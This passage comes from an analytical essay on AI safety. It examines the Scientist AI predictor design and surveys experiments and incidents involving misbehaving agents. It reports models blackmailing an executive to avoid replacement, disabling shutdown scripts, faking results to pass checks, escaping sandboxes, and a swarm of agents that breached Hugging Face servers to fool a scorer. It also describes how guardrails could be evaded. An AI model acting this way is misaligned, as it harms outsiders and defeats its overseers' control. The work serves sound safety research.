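Such a calculation produces a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of something after weighing every explanation by its initial plausibility and its fit with the evidence. Scientist AI would start by favouring simple explanations, then average over those that remain plausible given the evidence. If two equally probable explanations remain, and one implies that an action is harmless while the other implies a 60 percent chance of harm, the posterior probability of harm is 30 percent. According to *Superintelligent Agents*, ordinary training does not push a network to keep both explanations, so it may keep only the harmless one and estimate almost no risk.

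No computer can weigh every possible explanation of the world, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. A second component, the Explainer, helps by suggesting statements that may bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral, because a misleading suggestion does little harm if the Predictor evaluates it neutrally.

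Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and it doesn't choose them for their effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the network has had too little training.

### Training that ignores consequences

Accuracy alone does not make a predictor neutral. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who has to forecast the result. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true has a similar incentive if its forecasts can influence events.

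The proposed remedy is consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on what the system's outputs cause. The training software scores the Predictor only on how well its probabilities match a fixed set of records. This rules out reinforcement learning on results in the world and training on users' approval. Developers also may not compare saved versions after release and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. They may add later events to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

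Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not influence the selection of future Predictors. This would be a demanding rule for a business, because a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break it.

The rule concerns what training rewards, so the Predictor could still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, if asked. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows the behavior the rule is meant to prevent. A marker on a line moves one step left or right each turn, and publishing a forecast of a right step makes that step more likely. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +10 would exaggerate the chance of a right step whenever the marker was below 10, and of a left step whenever it was above.

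Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a fully consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If its forecasts push the marker right at −3, they must push it equally hard to the left at +3, and at zero they cannot push it either way. Such a predictor cannot steer the marker to +10 from every starting point, but it could steer it to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the system can express them, but they do not analyse either question.

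Forecasts that affect their own subject create a further problem. Suppose depositors read a system's forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the system publishes 5 percent, they leave their money in the bank and the true risk is 5 percent. If it publishes 90 percent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 90 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system publishes.

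Under the proposed solution, the Predictor would never make this choice. For each possible figure, it would estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published that figure. A separate program, called the scaffold, would then look for figures that match the estimates made for them. If several match, it would choose among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. If none match, it would take the closest. *Superintelligent Agents* had instead suggested asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

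Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem. Even a perfect solution would not remove the choice of what to publish. A program that publishes 5 percent helps save the bank, although people can at least read the rule that made it publish that number.

### Withholding an answer

The scaffold also includes a check, called the guardrail, that can withhold an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance. Before the user sees this figure, the guardrail has the Predictor estimate the probability that releasing it would lead to an event the designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30 percent, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user receives only a symbol that means "no prediction".

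The guardrail makes a second estimate, the chance of the same harm if the system says nothing. Bengio and colleagues compare the two in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The rule is:

withhold the answer if log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

Here α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero gives no figure for the second estimate, so suppose it is 5 percent and α is 0.5. Releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 2.1, so the guardrail would withhold it. But if the user would probably manage without help, and the risk was already 28 percent, the increase would be only 0.1. The guardrail would release the answer, even though the chance of harm was still 30 percent. Because the guardrail measures how much difference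 the answer makes, it may release dangerous information that is easy to find elsewhere.

A series of small increases in risk can also pass the guardrail. Twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.2 would all be below the threshold, but if the increases simply add up, together they take the chance of harm from 1 percent to about 36 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Even for a perfect predictor, their argument assumes that the guardrail keeps the total risk within an acceptable limit, and they say developers would have to check this for each harm and each way of using the system.

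The guardrail also depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm. If the Predictor were secretly pursuing a goal, it could get its own dangerous answers past the guardrail by reporting low risks.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to show that such a predictor is improbable. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with never answering at all. A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would be safe under their assumptions, but real training always stops short of that. Their theorem covers every stage along the way:

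probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad are defined by grouping all possible predictors into bands by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. A network begins with random settings, which make some predictors more likely than others. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

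For example, using invented figures, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by 100 million, the limit would be 10 percent. With a factor of a billion, the limit would be 100 percent and the theorem would be uninformative.

The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, so the argument depends almost entirely on the two terms. The paper argues that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. It gives the example of a mental health chatbot whose replies the Predictor screens. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100,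 the probability of making all of them would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

The paper warns that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration depends heavily on it. A single blind spot could produce all 10,000 mistakes. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 consistently fails to detect harm in replies with a warm tone. R_shell would then be at least 1 in 10,000, and training that multiplied the share by 1,000 would raise the limit to 10 percent. An appendix acknowledges more generally that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors commonly vary.

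The paper assumes C_bad rather than deriving it. It argues that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but such accidents are hard to rule out in a network with billions of adjustable settings. Neither number can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many with similar losses, though a search that found none would not prove it.

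The design also assumes that the initial plausibilities and the data are neutral, since somebody could choose them to make the posterior itself steer events. It further assumes that the designers specify the harm they want to avoid. The paper says that specifying harm well enough to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI, but that a rougher definition is enough for a guardrail.

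### Whether the predictor would come to model itself

The previous section's argument that agents resist shutdown applies only if the system's model of the world includes the system itself. The 2025 version of Scientist AI was meant to lack this self-knowledge. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that an AI can predict the world without modelling itself. This doubt is reasonable, because it is hard to predict a world that contains a widely used AI without taking that AI into account.

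The 2025 plan was to keep the Predictor ignorant of its situation. Each question would go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones, and the questions would avoid mentioning the AI. The 2026 design keeps the fresh copies but requires the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail and the treatment of self-fulfilling predictions both depend on those forecasts. So the reply to the objection is now that the system may know about itself, as long as training gives it no stake in what happens.

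One of LawZero's experiments suggests that the earlier plan would have been difficult anyway. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the types of disturbance they tested in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained. The experiment used ordinary language models, so it doesn't show that Scientist AI would do the same.

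A goal might also form inside the network without anyone rewarding it. *Superintelligent Agents* gives two reasons to think this unlikely. First, adding a hidden agenda to a theory of the world makes the theory longer, and the system favours short theories. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less plausible before any evidence is considered. Second, secret planning would use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions.

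The first reason applies to theories that the system writes out. It is weaker for the network that approximates them, because a goal hidden in the network's settings never has to appear in a written theory. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of finding out what a network knows but does not express. They fall back on the argument that a hidden goal could do serious harm only through many coordinated underestimates of risk, which are rare according to the theorem. This answer therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad too.

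### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns danger that arises within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the Predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. In the sum from the first section, the guarantee covers only part of M, the harm from misalignment, and none of U, the harm from misuse, or E, the harm from errors that people act on.

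The exclusion of agents is significant because the Predictor would be easy to turn into one. A user would only have to run it in a loop like the one Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, feeding the results of each action into the next question. *Superintelligent Agents* concedes that merely asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals.

To reduce misuse, which already happens with ordinary chatbots, the authors propose the guardrail and limits on access. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could ask only about facts. They couldn't ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. These measures could make U smaller than it would be for Karnofsky's tool, but only while whoever controls the system keeps them on. *Superintelligent Agents* accepts that technical measures won't be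 enough and also calls for laws and international treaties.

The restriction might also make the AI less useful. According to the critical essay, an AI that cannot act will struggle to distinguish causes from correlations, and laboratories whose AI can explore will stay ahead. A commenter replied that an AI can learn a lot about causes from the order of events and from what people have written about them. Under the Scientist AI proposal, the AI would suggest the experiments likely to settle the most uncertainty, scientists would run them, and the results would become new data. This largely answers the objection about causes but not the one about competition, since waiting for people to run each experiment takes time.

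### How much of the design exists

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no trained Predictor, and its authors have not verified that current methods could make one accurate enough. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, the cheapest approach, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. *Superintelligent Agents* acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the proposed methods for approximating a posterior only on short theories in specialised fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

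Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero's research page lists three papers: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and the experiment on disturbed language models. None reports results from a trained Predictor.

The part of the 2025 proposal most likely to matter in the next few years is its more modest short-term plan to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail for other AI systems, including agents. When an agent proposed an action, the guardrail would consider several reasonable readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance was too high. The critical essay calls the full design unworkable but supports this part.

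The theorem would not apply to such a guardrail, because the language model inside it was first trained to imitate human text and may have acquired goals from it. The guardrail also would not restrict AI to tools, since it would make agents safer to use instead of replacing them. The share of systems that follow the full design, c in the first section's formula, is probably close to zero today. Unless LawZero or someone else trains a competitive Predictor soon, the design will prevent very little near-term harm, even if the theory is sound.

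## Experiments that change a model's goals, training or freedom to act

There is no trained Scientist AI to compare with an ordinary model, but researchers have tested parts of the restriction separately by changing how a model learns, what goal it receives, or whether it can act. Most of these experiments put a model in an invented situation that encourages bad behaviour, so the rates of bad behaviour they find cannot be used to estimate M or U, the harm from misalignment and misuse. Differences in those rates between conditions are more informative because they provide evidence about m and u, the fractions of M and U that would remain under a restriction.

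### Training on results

A rule against giving models goals would stop developers from rewarding them for results. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether such rewards make models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as survival or resources. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes, where a program checks the answer, with models trained on human feedback, where people's ratings supply the reward. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, covers written plans to evade shutdown, hack computers, make copies of the model, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive people or pretend to share their aims. The models trained on outcomes produced more of these plans, but they also differed from the others in ways besides the reward, so the comparison can't show that the reward was the cause.

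Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided much of that problem by following one model through its training. They gave the benchmark's 76 tasks to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and had another language model judge the responses.

| Stage of training | What the model learned from | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
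|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Example answers | 25.0% |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | Automatic checks of its answers | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | Automatic checks of its answers | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen during preference training, the stage most like human feedback. Training on outcomes first raised it further, then reduced it to less than half its starting level. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5 percent after supervised training to 22.4 percent at the end.

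These results weaken the claim that rewarding outcomes generally produces instrumental goals, but they don't refute it. With only 76 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the final version runs from 5 to 20 percent. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55 percent of responses at the peak, although on 88 percent at the end. The researchers cut off each response at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have reached that limit before it described a plan. OLMo learned from problems with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics. Training an agent on long jobs in a realistic office or computer network might have a different effect.

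InstrumentalEval grades what models write, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded what 13 models did when given files, a command line and jobs with several steps. Each job could be done honestly but also offered a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the same company made from the same base model by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 percent. One job was to train and evaluate a small prediction program. R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never opened the program, and submitted an empty program file along with invented scores.

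This is fairly good evidence that training on results can encourage reward hacking, though Thaman notes that the two models differ in all their training after the base stage. The sample was small, with 40 separate jobs and 35 chains of linked jobs for each model, and R1-Zero is an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model also trained with reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard jobs. But Thaman found that models with cheating rates near zero cheated more when the jobs became harder.

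Thaman then made the shortcuts harder to reach. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had found a file containing the answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the work honestly. Across the benchmark, changes of this kind cut the rate of reward hacking by 88 percent without reducing success at the jobs. These changes restrict what the models can do, but much less than a ban on agents would, since the models could still run commands and finish the work by themselves.

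### Rewarding only one step at a time

Another way to alter training is to keep the rewards but stop a model from learning to plan for later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because it credits each step only with its own score. An overseer may raise that score if the step looks useful for the future, but what actually happens later cannot change it.

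In the simplest setup, a model reads a description of a program, writes ten tests for it, and then writes the program. Another language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover a good range of cases. The program's score is the share of those tests it passes.

Suppose the program has to say whether a number is prime. The model could write varied tests and then attempt a real solution. Or it could test only prime numbers, so that the right answer is always "yes", and write a program that says "yes" to everything. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

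| | Varied tests and a real attempt | Only "yes" tests and a program that always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model's tests with the total score from both steps, because the tests affect the later score, and so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA gives the tests a reward of 0.9 whether or not they are easy, so the model has no reason to prefer easy ones. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the two steps, ordinary training teaches the model to choose a first step that maximises r₁ + r₂, while MONA teaches it to choose one that maximises r₁ alone.

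Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, ten times with each method. They first told it to be a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to make much difference. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and earned high scores, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it earned lower scores but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scoring, so the length of the planning horizon is a convincing explanation for the difference.

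In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, then used the tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

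MONA resembles Scientist AI's rule against training on consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a small departure from such a rule can undo its benefit. When they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden code came back. A company that wanted the benefit would have to give up using whether a plan worked as feedback, which is one of the easiest kinds to get.

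MONA would not make a model into a tool, because an agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if its overseer approves of each step. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers, or by telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may prevent a model from finding good strategies that people would not have thought of. The experiments support limiting what training rewards, but they used small artificial settings with one or two kinds of cheating, and they don't show how much real harm such a limit would prevent.

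### A conflicting goal or a threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) changed the models' situation rather than their training. The study put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The model can send emails without anyone's approval.

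The researchers varied whether the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industry, that clashed with the company's new direction, and whether the company was about to replace the model. With both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, while no model did so with neither. The threat alone led most models to blackmail him at least occasionally, though generally less often than when there was also a goal conflict. In a separate scenario about leaking confidential documents, a goal conflict alone was enough to make models leak them.

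Even with the mailbox, the secret and the freedom to act, the model did no harm unless a conflicting goal or a threat gave it a motive. This seems to favour limiting a model's goals over limiting its actions. But models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only a threat, so removing the conflicting goal from the instructions did not remove the behaviour. They may have learned to protect themselves during training, or may have been continuing a story in which an AI under threat fights back. Deleting a goal from the instructions is easy, but it would not remove either of these causes.

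A no-actions limit would have stopped the model from sending the email. If a person had to send each message, the blackmail would have been a draft on an employee's screen, and most employees would presumably not send it. In the sum, m would be close to zero for this kind of harm. That estimate assumes somebody reads the drafts, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. The 96 percent rate therefore shows what models can do under pressure, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do it at work.

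### An unfinished task and an off-switch

According to the instrumental-goal argument, an agent will resist shutdown if shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirteen leading models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it was told that the computer was about to shut down, and it had enough access to disable the shutdown script.

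*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of such evidence, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. It calls this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown should come first. Clearer instructions reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 percent when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if that interfered with its current task, and to 2 percent when they said that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

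That last instruction resembles Herd's standing order to put shutdown first, and the result suggests such an order can work. A 2% failure rate is still high for a safety control. If that rate carried over, a company that had to stop an agent 1,000 times would fail about 20 times.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, that this kind of resistance may come from conflicting instructions and not from real instrumental goals. The fall from 67 to 2 percent supports them, because wording should have little effect on a model determined to survive but a large effect on one trying to work out which of two orders takes precedence. But the 67 percent is hard to explain entirely by confusion, because the instruction already covered the conflict and how to resolve it. Training that rewards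 finishing tasks may have left Grok 4 with a strong habit of finishing them, which would be a mild form of implicit agency and would not require a wish to survive.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the experiment involved only one kind of task, with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A tool restriction would have made the question irrelevant here, because a chatbot that reads one problem and writes one answer has no command line to disable a script with, and it has already stopped by the time the user reads the answer.

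### The same requests to a chatbot and to an agent

The experiments so far concern misalignment. Researchers can study misuse by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without the ability to act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues did this in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), using 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law and five models that anyone can download. Each model first answered as a chatbot, then received tools for tasks such as placing trades, retrieving patients' records or changing grades. A program checked every attempted action against a list of 20 forbidden ones.

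| Model | Requests refused in chat | Requests leading to an unsafe action with tools | Unsafe actions among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column is the most relevant to the restriction. Qwen refused about 289 of the requests in chat, but with tools it took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289. If its developer had offered it only as a chatbot, it would have refused those 150 requests.

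The chatbots also failed to refuse between 24 and 56 percent of the harmful requests, and a restriction to tools would leave those answers available. Mistral failed to refuse 56 percent of requests as a chatbot but took an unsafe action on only 35 percent as an agent. Gemma and Command R had lower rates as agents too. A chatbot's answer may do less harm than an agent's action, because it may contain nothing useful and somebody still has to carry it out. But a person who intends harm may be willing to act on it, so these rates don't establish that u is much below 1.

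The comparison has other weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in their requests to agents but not in their requests to chatbots, so some of the gap may come from phrasing. Their agents were also very simple. They had no memory or planning and responded to a single request, so they were closer to the "tool call" row in Mitchell's scale of autonomy than to an agent that works for hours. Some forbidden actions were procedural, such as leaving the approval field blank on a form.

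Among requests refused in chat, adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions reduced unsafe actions from 37 to 11 percent for Llama and from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, compared with neutral instructions. Qwen's rate fell proportionally less, from 63 to 39 percent, and Mistral's barely changed. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well respond differently.

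*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) includes more recent models and shows that refusal rates can be misleading. It compares a model alone with the same model inside software that turns it into a scientific agent. GPT-6 Luna refused 46 percent of direct harmful requests when used alone, but only 8.7 percent inside an agent called DrugAgent. Yet the share of requests that got a successful harmful answer was 2.7 percent for the model alone and 1.3 percent for the agent. The agent evidently failed at many requests without refusing them.

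The result was very different for GPT-5.5 when an automated attacker kept rewriting each request to get past the model's refusals. Harmful success rose from 2 percent for the model alone to 60 percent inside each of two chemistry agents, while refusals fell from 80 percent to 6 and 8 percent. Using the model without the agent software would therefore have prevented nearly all of the persistent attacker's successes in this test, but none for someone who simply asked GPT-6 Luna. Whether a restriction reduces misuse seems to depend heavily on the model, the surrounding software and how hard the person tries, so an average over all three would hide most of the important differences.

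### Training agents to stay within bounds

Developers who want to keep agents can try to train them better. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new Mythos is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse.

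If harm were proportional to this behaviour, only 8 percent of the harm would remain with the newer model. A no-actions limit might achieve a similar reduction, but with the newer model people could also keep using their agents. Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it is evidence against the idea that only a restriction can reduce M quickly.

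*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine job in a sandbox with a security flaw and places something useful outside as bait. It has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may say that the job is urgent, but they never authorise the model to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one so that nothing real is at risk.

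Siren measures how often a model reaches outside, how often it uses what is there, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification. The rate of unjustified use, the strictest measure, was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But the newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They seem to have learned to leave what is outside alone much more reliably than to stay inside. An attempt to get out can do damage even if the model takes nothing, for example if it disables a protection on the way.

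Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models improved. Its researchers think example data and reinforcement learning in environments with boundaries may have helped. If so, reinforcement learning can reduce misbehaviour as well as cause it, depending on what developers reward. This would be consistent with the fall at the end of OLMo's training.

Simple additions at the time of use also worked. Describing the sandbox and its rules, and telling the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, reduced attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent. Anthropic combined this with a way for models to report flaws and with auto mode, a program that checks each action before it runs. Without any new training, unjustified use then fell from 25.8 percent to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5, and to zero for the five other models. This result may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Anthropic also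 used Siren to tune auto mode, and a check tends to do best on the scenarios it was tuned on.

These tests also suggest that the no-actions limit can fail when it depends on a barrier around a capable agent. A sandbox is one such barrier, and Siren exists because real sandboxes have flaws that nobody anticipated. Giving the model no way to run commands at all is harder to get around, but makes the model much less useful.

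### When a model suspects a test

All of these rates apply to real use only if models behave the same way in tests. *Agentic Misalignment* gave an early reason to doubt that they do. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning the belief at random, so the belief may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the gap is large enough to make low rates hard to interpret in newer models, which more often suspect that they are being tested.

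Those models are more suspicious that they are being tested. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this improves or worsens behaviour. Such an estimate is important because suspicion could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

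A rough calculation shows how much could depend on this. Let s be the share of sandbox scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and suppose that it never misuses anything in those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios is then:

rate when unsuspecting = observed rate ÷ (1 − s)

If s were 43 percent, the 3.1 percent rate for Mythos 5.2 would become 5.4 percent, and most of the improvement over Mythos 5 would remain. If s were 95 percent, the rate would be 62 percent, worse than Mythos 5's 39 percent. Suspicion would have to affect about 92 percent of scenarios to hide an unchanged rate, even if Mythos 5 had suspected nothing. The 43 percent figure is far lower, but it comes from a different set of tests. A sandbox with an obvious hole and a password just outside may look more like a test than an ordinary conversation does.

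The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

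Models may behave differently when there are signs that they are being monitored, and limiting what they can do avoids part of this problem. A model without a network connection cannot send anything over the network, whether or not it detects such signs, and engineers can check the connection without relying on the model's answers. Better training doesn't give the same assurance until researchers can measure behaviour that doesn't depend on those signs.

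## Incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions

Blocking an agent's network access protects outsiders only if the block is complete. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing without internet access got online anyway and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reports on such incidents describe harm to real systems, which the experiments in the previous section deliberately avoided, but the reports come from a few unusual settings.

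### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a program and a flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and its instructions say that it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

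On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, and let some run for days. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

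On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message where agents in other sandboxes could read it. It asked for help, and others answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned each other work and set up rules for vetoing risky steps.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But many wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent most of their effort looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that the site's users had left exposed online. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 100 that joined around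 the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, and they would have received full marks for submitting the flags they already had.

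Many agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A few refused to take part. During the attack, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request a dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering. No agent tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

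OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, engineers repaired the affected system and restarted the tests three days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

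Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. It said so publicly a day later.

### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them. They spent six days at its offices, where they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board. They traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board that week. Their figures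 for agents and messages are therefore probably close to the true totals.

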